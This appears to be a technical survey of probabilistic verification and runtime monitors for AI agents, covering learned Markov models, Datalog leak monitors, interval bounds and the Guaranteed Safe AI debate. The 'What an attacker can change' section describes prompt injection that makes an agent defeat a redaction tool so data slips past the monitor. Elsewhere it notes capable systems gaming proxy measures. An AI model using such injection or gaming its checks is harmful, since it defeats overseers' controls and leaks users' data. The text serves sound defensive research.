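Another approach is to learn from the traces how much of the past matters. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the agent's actions and the responses into categories. The Alergia algorithm then arranges the recorded sequences in a tree with a branch for each different history, and merges branches that continue in similar ways. Histories that continue differently remain separate states. For the folder agent, with enough data, the algorithm would separate "no failure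 yet" from "after a failure", even if nobody had thought to record that distinction.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested the method on an agent that looks for security weaknesses in 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, with 20 runs on each. In one model, the agent exploited a usable weakness immediately after finding it only 30% of the time and otherwise kept exploring. All 20 runs in that example eventually succeeded, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

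The learned models also helped a much smaller language model, which succeeded in 3 of 60 runs on its own and in 17 of 60 with the most effective form of guidance. This is good evidence that the learned models capture useful strategies, but little evidence that their probabilities are accurate enough for a safety limit.

### Keeping the agent's choices open

A learned Markov chain combines the agent's decisions and their consequences in the same probabilities. If engineers change the prompt, the agent may choose differently, and all the probabilities may be out of date. To learn an MDP, engineers instead record the agent's action at each step and count the outcomes of each action separately, so the probabilities describe only the consequences.

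*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that builds such an MDP while the agent works. Each tool call updates the counts, and Storm regularly recalculates quantities such as the chance of success and the expected number of steps. If a value crosses a threshold, the monitor can alert a person or trigger an automatic response. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, RepairAgent searches the code with probability 0.75 and looks for similar function calls with probability 0.25.

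The proposed queries compute the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps. These values describe the best policy available in the model, which may be much better than the agent's own. Suppose searching the code leads to a fix with probability 0.5, and looking for similar calls leads to one with probability 0.8. The highest probability of success is then 0.8, but an agent that chooses the first action 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.575. To predict what the agent will do, the monitor should also use the recorded frequencies of its choices, which give the induced chain.

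Koohestani presents the system as a proof of concept and reports no measurements of its accuracy. Developers must define the states by hand. TriCEGAR, a 2026 system by Koohestani and colleagues, automates this step. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, it uses decision trees to derive the yes-or-no facts from execution logs and then builds an MDP for monitoring.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can also learn a model of their environment, often one that compresses observations such as camera images into a small set of states. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points to methods that measure how far such a model's behaviour differs from the real environment's. A model checker can then verify the agent's policy in the model and allow for the measured error.

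Current error estimates for learned models are conservative, and they often assume that the agent has explored every state or that the data will always come from the same distribution. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot met no forklifts on its few visits there. The proposed remedy, which no practical system fully implements yet, is to update the error estimates as the robot works and to treat rarely visited routes as unverified.

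### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval model states the uncertainty openly by giving each probability a range. Suppose that in 300 recorded attempts, the folder agent deletes a needed file 15 times and fails harmlessly 75 times. The 95% intervals run from about 0.03 to 0.08 for deletion and from about 0.2 to 0.3 for harmless failure. The risk is lowest when both probabilities are at the bottom of their ranges and highest when both are at the top:

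0.03 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.0375 and 0.08 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.114.

If the operators allow a risk of 12%, the agent passes for every combination of probabilities within the ranges. If they allow 5%, the data are inconclusive. Each range has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the result holds with at least 90% confidence.

For larger models, value iteration needs one more step. The checker first gives every next state the lowest probability in its range. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and raising each state's probability to at most the top of its range. For the folder agent, *lost* gets 0.08, another attempt gets 0.3, and *tidied* gets the remaining 0.62. The result also holds if the probabilities change between attempts but stay within their ranges.

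Ranges are especially useful for choosing a policy. Suppose the agent could also move files to an archive, and the traces contain five runs in which it did so, all without losing anything. These runs are compatible with a risk of up to 45%, at 95% confidence, but a model built from raw frequencies would put the risk at zero and make archiving look like the best choice. A robust policy, which is chosen for its worst case within the ranges, would use the familiar method until there was more data on archiving. Delgrange describes a similar rule from reinforcement learning, called safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it performs at least as well as the old one in every model consistent with the data. Existing methods need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite models.

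The ranges cover only sampling error, not the error from a model that ignores relevant history. In the earlier set of 200 attempts, 10 deletions give a range of about 2.4% to 9%, but the agent deleted a file in 10% of its later attempts. Treating later attempts as a separate state accounts for this difference, but that state has only 50 attempts, so its range is wider, from 3.3% to 21.8%. More detailed states make the Markov assumption more plausible but leave fewer observations for estimating each probability.

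## Bounding the risk of a sequence of tool calls

A learned model predicts what an agent will do next, and its predictions can become outdated when the agent changes. A monitor that checks each tool call just before it runs doesn't need these predictions, because it has already observed the agent's calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a monitor. Its model covers only what each tool does to data, for example that a copy of a confidential file is also confidential. The monitor pauses each call, computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would violate a security policy, and blocks the call if the bound exceeds a limit.

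### Facts and rules in Datalog

Datalog is a language for deducing new facts from known ones. The fact sensitive(b) could mean that the file b.txt contains sensitive data. The rule "sensitive(copy) :- sensitive(b)" means that the copy is sensitive if b.txt is. A comma on the right-hand side of a rule means "and", and two rules with the same left-hand side express "or".

Rules can also refer to themselves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) defines an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. This definition covers chains of dependencies of any length. The paper's monitor, FORGE, can block a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and a secret. Datalog suits this purpose because its evaluation always ends with a single result when the list of facts is finite.

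A Datalog monitor uses logic programming, in which the computer runs logical rules as a program. It derives conclusions only about one run, from the facts recorded so far. Program logics such as the preexpectation calculus are instead used to prove statements about a randomized program.

FORGE needs every fact to be true or false, but many facts about data come from classifiers that output probabilities. Suppose an agent wants to send a text based on two messages, and a classifier gives the messages probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing company secrets. If the monitor counts a message as secret only if its probability is above 0.5, it treats both as harmless and lets the text through. But the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 0.7. Probabilistic Datalog keeps the probabilities and applies the limit only to the final probability.

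### Two answers for the same leak

In the main example of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent redacts a.txt, merges the result with b.txt, copies the merged file and sends the copy to an outside company. A classifier puts the probability of sensitive content at 0.9 for a.txt and 0.2 for b.txt. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. In Datalog, with file names chosen for readability, this becomes:

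```
0.9 :: sensitive(a).
0.2 :: sensitive(b).
0.1 :: redact_fail.

sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(a), redact_fail.
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(redacted).
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(result)   :- sensitive(merged).
```

The monitor adds the rules one by one as the agent issues its commands. When the agent tries to send the file, the monitor computes the probability of sensitive(result).

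Most earlier versions of probabilistic Datalog assume that the three starting facts are independent. The redacted file is then sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The merged file is sensitive if either part is, which has probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

Without this assumption, only upper and lower limits follow from the three probabilities. Two events can't both happen more often than the rarer one, so the redacted file is sensitive with probability at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the merged file is sensitive with probability at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The following 100 runs reach this maximum and match all three starting probabilities:

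| Runs | a.txt | b.txt | Redaction | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | sensitive | harmless | fails | yes |
| 20 | sensitive | sensitive | works | yes |
| 60 | sensitive | harmless | works | no |
| 10 | harmless | harmless | works | no |

If the operators set a risk limit of 0.28, a monitor that calculates risk by assuming independence allows the file to be sent, and one that uses the worst case blocks it.

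### Failures that happen together

The gap can be much wider than 0.028. Suppose the folder agent wants to delete a file that is needed with probability 0.3 and has no backup with probability 0.1. If these are independent, the chance of losing a needed file for good is 3%, which is within a limit of 5%. In the worst case, the file is needed whenever it has no backup, and the chance is 10%. This is plausible, since people are more likely to need a new file, which last night's backup won't contain.

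The independence assumption is particularly unsafe when an agent runs the same tool twice. If the agent redacts a.txt a second time, the chance that both runs fail is 0.1² = 0.01 under independence, and the estimated leak risk falls from 0.272 to 0.207. But a tool that missed a name because it doesn't recognise it will normally miss it again, so the chance that both runs fail stays at 0.1. An agent could therefore reduce the estimated risk from a.txt to almost nothing by repeating the command, without removing any more names.

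Representing all uses of the tool by one fact, redact_fail, gives the right answer for repeated runs on one file, but it forces the tool to fail on both or neither of two different files. If both files are certainly sensitive and the agent merges them after redaction, the model would give a leak risk of 0.1, although the failures could occur in different runs, which would raise the risk to 0.2.

Using a different tool for the second pass may not make the failures independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and more accurate models agreed more often. The questions tested knowledge rather than redaction, so the result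 only suggests that two redaction models could miss the same names.

Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues (2025) had already dropped the independence assumption in Praline, the system they present in *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs*. In one of their examples, a small model of heart disease, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.07%, whereas accounting for the known correlations between symptoms and test results gives a range of 1.5% to 2.1%. Praline's users can state the correlations they know, and the system computes a range of probabilities that allows for the unknown ones.

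Such knowledge lowers the bound. If redaction failures are known to be independent of whether a.txt is sensitive, the worst case in the leak example falls from 0.3 to 0.09 + 0.2 = 0.29. Without such knowledge, the bound can become useless in a long run. For example, the folder agent's risk for ten folders is about 50% if failures are independent, but 67% in the worst case. From fifteen folders on, the worst case is 100%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach.

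### From an exact answer to a fast one

Adding and taking minimums step by step doesn't always give the exact worst case. If the agent copies b.txt and merges the copy with the original, the sum rule gives 0.4, but the merged file is sensitive only when b.txt is, so the exact worst case is 0.2.

The exact method considers all facts together. In the leak example there are six: the three starting facts and one each for the redacted, merged and copied files. Each can be true or false, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The program assigns an unknown probability to each combination and looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of a leak, under these conditions:

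- No probability is negative, and all of them add up to 1.
- Combinations that break a rule, such as a harmless original with a sensitive copy, have probability 0.
- The combinations in which a starting fact is true add up to that fact's probability, or to a value within its range if only a range is known.

This is a linear program because every condition and the goal are sums of the unknowns. But each additional fact doubles the number of unknowns, so 30 facts give more than a billion.

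Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, so that they can get an answer while the agent waits. They first split longer rules so that every deduced fact depends on at most two others, which lets them write each rule as an equation between these probabilities. For "or", the equation is P(u or w) = P(u) + P(w) − P(u and w). For 30 facts, the probabilities form a square table with 496 different entries.

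Some tables of numbers can't come from real events. Suppose three facts each have probability 0.4 and no two are ever true together. Their probabilities add up to 1.2, which is impossible. The method excludes this table by requiring that the average square of any weighted sum is not negative. If S is the number of true facts, the average of (1 − S)² under this table is 1 − 2 × 1.2 + 1.2 = −0.2, which violates the requirement. A table that meets this requirement for all weights is called positive semidefinite. The search for the highest risk among such tables is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

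The relaxation can't underestimate the maximum. Every distribution over the 64 combinations produces a table that meets all the conditions, so the search covers all of them. It may also cover tables that no distribution produces, but these can only raise the maximum. A call that stays within the limit under the relaxation would therefore also stay within it under the exact method.

The result can be too high, however, and the published conditions are looser than they need to be. They don't require the probability of a pair of facts to be non-negative, or to be no greater than the probability of either fact. In the example, they allow a leak risk of about 0.50, and adding these two requirements brings it back to 0.30. The experimental results are so close to the exact ones that the software probably includes similar requirements. Even with both additions, the conditions require only that a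 copy is as likely to be sensitive as its original, not that the two are sensitive in the same runs. They therefore give 0.4 instead of 0.2 for b.txt merged with its own copy.

### Experiments on recorded commands

The researchers tested the method on recorded runs, so no live agent had to respond to a blocked call. They used 197 sequences of shell commands from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 runs of tool-calling agents from ATBench. They assigned each command one of five effects on data: it passes sensitivity on, merges it from several files, may remove it, creates a clean file, or creates a sensitive file. The shell commands never sent data anywhere, so they added a final step that did. They generated the classifier ranges and redaction failure rates at random, and excluded tasks with more than 12 facts and rules, which were too large for the exact method.

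The evaluation compared the relaxation with three other methods. Praline, like the relaxation, computes a safe upper bound. A Monte Carlo method runs the Datalog program 10,000 times with independently drawn facts. A deterministic monitor first rounds each probability to true or false, and the results use its best rounding threshold. Each solver had 15 seconds per task.

The table shows results for the shell commands at three risk limits. The first number in each cell is precision, the share of blocked actions that should have been blocked. The second is recall, the share of actions needing to be blocked that were blocked.

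| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| semidefinite relaxation | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.971 / 1.000 |
| Monte Carlo | 1.000 / 0.600 | 1.000 / 0.702 | 1.000 / 0.636 |
| deterministic | 0.986 / 0.716 | 1.000 / 0.702 | 0.969 / 0.939 |

On ATBench, the relaxation also had perfect recall. Its precision was perfect except at the limit of 0.8, where it was 0.983, compared with 0.996 for Praline. The relaxation's average delay was much shorter, at 221 milliseconds on the shell commands and 303 on ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline. On six tasks about information leaks in cryptographic software, the relaxation was slower, taking 1,927 milliseconds compared with 330 for Praline.

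These scores measure how closely each method matches the exact worst case, not how many leaks it prevents. An action "should be blocked" if its risk, as computed by the exact linear program, exceeds the limit, whether or not any data leaked. Any safe upper bound has perfect recall by this definition, so the informative results for the relaxation are its precision and its speed on small tasks.

The comparison also exaggerates how much assuming independence lowers recall. The Monte Carlo method drew each fact's probability at random from its range, while the exact method could use the top of the range. In a second experiment, Monte Carlo also used the top, and its recall at a limit of 0.2 rose from 0.600 to 0.958. Most of the missed cases at that limit were therefore due to the lower probabilities, not to the independence assumption. At a limit of 0.5, recall rose only to 0.830.

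Assuming independence can also overestimate risk. If three files each have a 20% chance of being sensitive but are always sensitive together, a file that merges them has a 20% chance of being sensitive, but assuming independence gives 49%. When the researchers declared that all input files were positively correlated, Monte Carlo's precision at a limit of 0.2 fell to 0.606, while the relaxation's precision stayed at 0.982.

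### Measured failure rates

In practice, the 0.1 in the example has to come from a test. If a redaction tool fails on k of N test documents, Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval,

u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution. In plain terms, u is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability α. With 10 failures in 100 documents and α = 0.05, u is about 0.164, so the bound on the leak risk rises from 0.3 to 0.364.

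*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests of language models. The more conservative Clopper–Pearson interval is a sensible choice for a safety bound because it guarantees at least the stated confidence.

But that guarantee covers only sampling error, so it holds only if the test documents resemble the real ones. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested detectors of personal data on 100 clean texts and 560 messy ones with typos, abbreviations or missing punctuation. One detector, a small language model, missed 8.3% of the 350 items of personal data in the clean texts. The 95% upper limit on its miss rate from that test would be about 11%, but it missed 21.3% of the items in the messy texts.

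A published average can mislead in other ways. According to *RedactionBench* (2026), redaction models tend to do best on their own developers' benchmarks. *REDACT* (2026) found that Presidio, a widely used detector, recognised only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1. The rate must also be measured per document, because one missed name is enough for a leak. If a tool misses one item in a thousand, and its misses are independent, it fails on about 5% of documents with 50 items.

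A tool's failure rate can be measured carefully. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested a tool that removes names and signs of race from police reports. They used real reports from across the United States and counted a report as a failure if a single required item remained. A language model looked for missed items, and the researchers corrected its results using a sample checked by people, because the model might miss the same items as the redaction tool. The failure rate was 3.3%, whereas prosecutors' offices that used the tool had reported incomplete redaction in about 0.7% of cases. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that user complaints are a poor basis for a safety bound.

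### What an attacker can change

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Solko-Breslin and colleagues include these attacks in their threat model, along with attackers who know the policy and the failure rates, but they assume that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. They suggest that this could hold if the tools receive only trusted input or withstand manipulated text, but they don't test it.

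Prompt injection breaks this assumption if the attacker can influence the text that reaches the tool. An injected instruction could tell the agent to spell out account numbers in words before it redacts the file. In the *REDACT* tests, Presidio found only 7% of disguised items. If redaction always fails, the worst-case leak risk in the example rises from 0.3 to 1. Allowing for every possible correlation doesn't protect against this, because the calculation still assumes a failure rate of 0.1. The test data also don't represent the attack, because they contained no documents written to defeat the tool.

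The rules for individual commands are more robust, because copying a file copies its contents no matter who suggested the command. But an attacker can look for commands whose rules are wrong or missing. Even the simple shell commands in the experiment included xargs, which runs other commands, so the researchers had to work out its effects by hand. Agents also write their own scripts, and nobody can prepare rules for those in advance.

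*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by observing what a command does. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. These records are not always enough to determine exactly how data flowed, so the system assumes the worst: if a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the sensitivity of the first. The system raised false alarms on 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless runs it could model, in some cases because a search through the whole disk had opened secret files. It can block background processes and database queries but doesn't yet track data through them. Tether uses fixed labels such as "secret", and Sistla and colleagues leave probabilities to future work.

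A bound that holds only when there is no attacker can still be useful, because agents also leak data by mistake. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks with no attacker, and no agent completed all 12 correctly and safely.

### The past run and the future run

The leak bound of 0.3 applies to the file the agent is about to send, given the commands it has already issued. It requires no assumptions about what the agent or its environment will do next. A reachability probability includes the rest of the run, so it requires a model of the agent and its environment.

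A limit on the risk of each action therefore doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. A monitor with a 5% limit per action would allow every attempt by the folder agent on a quiet server, even though the risk over the run is 6.7%. The same monitor would let an agent send 20 files that each have a 4% risk of leaking sensitive data, although the chance of at least one leak could be as high as 80%.

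The operators could instead ask how likely it is that at least one file is sensitive among those already sent and the next one. In Datalog, this takes one extra rule for each file. The monitor would then block the next file if the total bound exceeded the limit, but during a long run this could soon stop the agent from sending any more files.

*ProbGuard* can also intervene earlier, when a learned model predicts danger several steps ahead. The Datalog monitor lets the agent merge and copy sensitive files and intervenes only when the agent tries to send one. This is early enough to prevent a leak, since no data has left the system. It is too late if the harm builds up through steps that the policy doesn't check, such as when the agent overwrites the only clean version of a file before asking to send the merged one.

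## Whether a guarantee about a model holds in the world

A probability computed by a model checker or a program logic is a fact about a model. To draw a conclusion about a real agent from it, an operator needs an argument with these premises:

- Proof: in the model, the probability of violating the property is at most some stated limit.
- Coverage: the model includes everything the real agent and its environment can do that affects the property.
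- Specification: every real harm violates the property.

If all of these conditions hold, the real system causes harm with at most the stated probability. If coverage or specification fails only occasionally, the argument still gives a limit. A run can end in harm only if it violates the property in a way the model describes, does something the model leaves out, or causes a harm the property doesn't mention, so the real risk is at most the sum of these three probabilities. Suppose a proof limits the risk in the model to one in a million, but one run in a hundred does something the model omits. The limit on the real risk is then about 1%, and proving a lower risk in the model would barely change it.

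### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known proposal to base AI safety on this kind of argument. It argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

In their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system consists of a policy, a world model (their term for the environment model), a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a function

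m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over possible next states and observations. The specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of staying safe. The verifier computes or estimates this value, and the system qualifies if it falls within a permitted range.

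If every set contains exactly one distribution, the world model is as precise as an ordinary MDP. Larger sets represent uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. For example, when the condition of the folder agent's server is unknown, the set for an attempt contains both the quiet row and the busy row, and the verifier has to consider the worst case, a risk of 0.2. Interval models also fit the definition.

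Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, including everything the real system can do and possibly more. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider only the top three levels strong enough. At level 9, the true probability of failure is never higher than the verifier's figure. Interval iteration meets this standard if the user takes the upper end of the interval, but plain value iteration doesn't.

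### Proving the property

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, disputes that anyone can supply such proofs for neural networks. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the network's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the task, but the result would not apply to the real network.

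This is a good objection to proofs about a network's inner workings, but there are other ways to establish a proof's premise. COOL-MC, for example, needs only the network's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI works and have a verifier check the AI's outputs before they take effect.

A more sweeping objection is that the proofs are impossible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that no AI can be both fully general and verifiably safe. The argument rests on these results:

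- Rice's theorem (1953): no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.
- Trakhtenbrot's theorem (1950): no algorithm can decide for every statement of first-order logic whether it is true in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to the set of all possible finite hardware configurations.
- A new theorem on self-modification, which follows from Rice's: under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether a step of self-modification will preserve its safety.

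Each result concerns a single algorithm that has to give the right answer in infinitely many cases. A model checker has an easier task because it checks one property of one model with finitely many states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle any such case, though it may take far too long. An individual proof can also cover infinitely many models. For example, the invariant 1 − (14/15)ⁿ gives the folder agent's risk for every number of folders, although no algorithm can find such a formula for every program.

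The paper also proves that a program can fool any verifier that checks its behaviour on only finitely many inputs and accepts it if that behaviour is correct. The program behaves well on those inputs and badly on the rest. This is a sound argument against relying on tests, but it doesn't apply to a proof about a program's code, because such a proof also covers untested inputs. The argument has more force for a language model inside an agent, because querying the model in every state of an MDP doesn't show how it responds to other prompts.

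The most striking conclusion, that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a program counts as safe if it answers every input. Each self-modification adds 1 to all of its answers, except that a program that answers 0 to the input 0 becomes one that never answers anything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that starts by answering 1 to every input will answer 2 to every input after one modification, then 3, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that every version is safe.

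The result rules out a universal certifier for systems that can rewrite themselves in any way. An agent with a new prompt or language model therefore needs a new check, unless someone has proved that every permitted change is safe. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that restricting the permitted changes can remove the obstacle, with some loss of generality.

### Machine-written proofs

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), from the RiSE group at Microsoft Research, describes how AI agents wrote more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs in a few weeks, for around 50 data structures from a standard textbook. One researcher provided most of the oversight. Also in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that depends on 29,511 smaller theorems.

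Neither project needed an environment model, because a sorting program is correct if it returns the same items in order, regardless of who uses it or why, and Fermat's theorem is about whole numbers. For the folder agent, a prover can quickly derive the risk of 1/15 from the probabilities 0.05 and 0.25, but only observation can show that the agent deletes a needed file in 5% of its attempts.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also help write the environment model as a probabilistic program, which people could then inspect, but they expect accurate prediction to be one of the main challenges. A program can check a proof without any data about the world, but checking whether a model is accurate requires data that someone has to collect.

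In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann argues that as proofs grow in number and size, trust depends more and more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. People therefore need to examine these most carefully. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools that produce verified software but doesn't regard them as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

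### Wrong numbers and missing structure

A model can fail to cover the real system because its probabilities are wrong or because it leaves out something that can happen. Interval models deal with wrong probabilities. For the folder agent with 300 recorded attempts, they gave a risk between 0.0375 and 0.114.

Now suppose that a sync process runs every night and, because of a wrong setting, deletes 10% of the folders that the agent has marked as done. In the model, *tidied* leads only back to itself, so nothing can go wrong after the agent has finished. The real risk is

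1/15 + 14/15 × 0.1 = 0.16,

which is well outside the interval. More data of the same kind would not help. With 30,000 attempts in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.063 to 0.070 and still exclude the real risk. The traces end when the agent reports that it is done, so they contain no sign of the sync process.

If the modeller adds an arrow from *tidied* to *lost* with probability 0.1, the original data give a range of 13.4% to 20.3%, which contains the real risk. The calculation is as easy as before, but the modeller has to know that the arrow belongs there.

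Detecting a slightly wrong probability takes a lot of data. The operators would need about 4,000 attempts to tell a deletion probability of 0.06 from one of 0.05 with reasonable confidence. A transition missing from the model can be much easier to detect, since a single tidied folder that disappears overnight contradicts the model. If the operators thought to check 20 finished folders the next morning, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one such case.

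### How much of the world a model can cover

A model of the physical world can have many such omissions. Biology has no complete set of rules from which a program could derive what will happen to a patient or an ecosystem. Even with complete rules, a prediction would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what was then possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, each far more complex than the simulated one.

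When engineers use formal proofs for physical machines, they mainly verify the software. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did this for the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check could rule out certain programming errors, but not a broken transistor or an unexpected gust of wind. Despite heavy investment, self-driving cars come without a proof that they won't crash.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time on threat modelling, in which people list what could go wrong and ask directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

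Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is true, but a good threat model does too. With a formal model, a program can also calculate what the assumptions imply together. Few people would guess from a list of threats that a 5% chance of deletion per attempt leads to a 75% chance of losing a file somewhere in twenty folders.

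They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough for people to build accurate models. This argument is weaker, because a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every route. The AI's own predictions may also exist only as patterns in a neural network that no person can check.

### Margins, over-approximation and safe modes

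An imperfect model can still be very useful. Engineers' models of bridges, for example, are approximations. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers could compare their formulas with many similar bridges over many years, and traffic isn't aimed at a bridge's weak points as an attack would be.

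The possible error of a model can be part of the guarantee. Suppose a policy provably stays safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before. The policy then stays safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. The formula shows how much an inaccurate model weakens the guarantee, but the value of ε has to come from evidence outside the model. An operator who did not know about the sync process would have set ε much too low.

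Over-approximation avoids the need for exact predictions. The model may include events that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people in this way, with a set of possible behaviours instead of a precise forecast. For the folder agent, the model could allow for any unknown process that deletes up to a share s of the finished folders. The risk is then at most

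1/15 + 14/15 × s.

This bound is 16% for s = 0.1, but 100% if nothing is known about s. The sceptics doubt that anyone can find bounds for open environments that are both safe and informative. Finding them is difficult because a useful bound requires a good reason to believe that s is small.

Sometimes engineers can create such a reason by changing the environment. If the agent moves each finished folder to storage that no other process can write to, s is zero for as long as that protection works. The engineers then have to verify the protection, which is a much smaller task than modelling every process on the server. There is good evidence that this approach can work for software. Ammann recounts that a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA put formally verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and that the components withstood sustained attacks by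 security testers.

The third proposal is to use a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches the agent to a safe mode if they disagree. The folder agent could simply stop, but a self-driving car in traffic needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe halt. Some designs let the main controller act only while the backup could still take over safely. The model then has to be right for only a few steps at a time. With ε = 0.001, the probability that it is right for two steps is 99.8%.

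A safe mode helps only if the monitor detects the problem before the harm becomes irreversible. If the agent handles 50 folders a day and the operators check them every morning, the sync process will delete about five before the first alarm. The loss is permanent unless there is a recent backup.

A proof combined with a monitor provides a conditional guarantee and a test of some of its conditions. Sceptics argue that needing a monitor shows there is no real guarantee, and they have a point about the word "guarantee". The combination can still be worth having, but how often the monitor detects a false condition has to be measured, because the proof doesn't establish it.

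### Capturing the harm

Even with a perfect model, a guarantee doesn't rule out a harm that the checked property fails to describe. An agent that overwrites a needed file with an empty one obeys a rule against deleting files, and an agent that does nothing obeys almost any rule that only forbids bad outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law).

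Ordinary gaps in the data matter too. Suppose the folder's users have marked only four-fifths of the files they need, and the agent deletes needed files at the same rate whether or not they are marked. If the recorded probability of deleting a needed file is 0.05, another 0.0125 is wrongly recorded as success. The real risk is then 0.0625/0.75, or 8.3%, instead of 6.7%.

A general definition of harm would avoid the need for a separate list in each case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. For a deleted file, the default is that the file still exists, and the better action would have been to leave it alone. For advice from a chatbot, someone would have to decide what the default is, how good each outcome is and what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues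 call the definition a starting point and say it would be challenging to apply in a complex model.

Narrow properties are easier to state, and the choice of property greatly affects how hard a guarantee is to prove. In the debate about machines that make DNA, Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". This objection applies fully to one proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a sequence is below a set limit. Comparing sequences with a list could be enough for another of the paper's proposals, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. But a list of forbidden sequences lets new dangerous ones through, and a list of approved sequences blocks useful new ones.

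### A board game and the web

Noughts and crosses meets all the premises. The game has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions, so a program can check every one. The rules state every legal move and define what it means to lose. An exhaustive search shows that a perfect player never loses. The model allows every legal reply without assigning probabilities, so this result, unlike the earlier one for Nim, needs no assumption about the opponent's skill. The rules of chess are just as complete, but with around 10⁴⁴ positions an exhaustive proof is infeasible.

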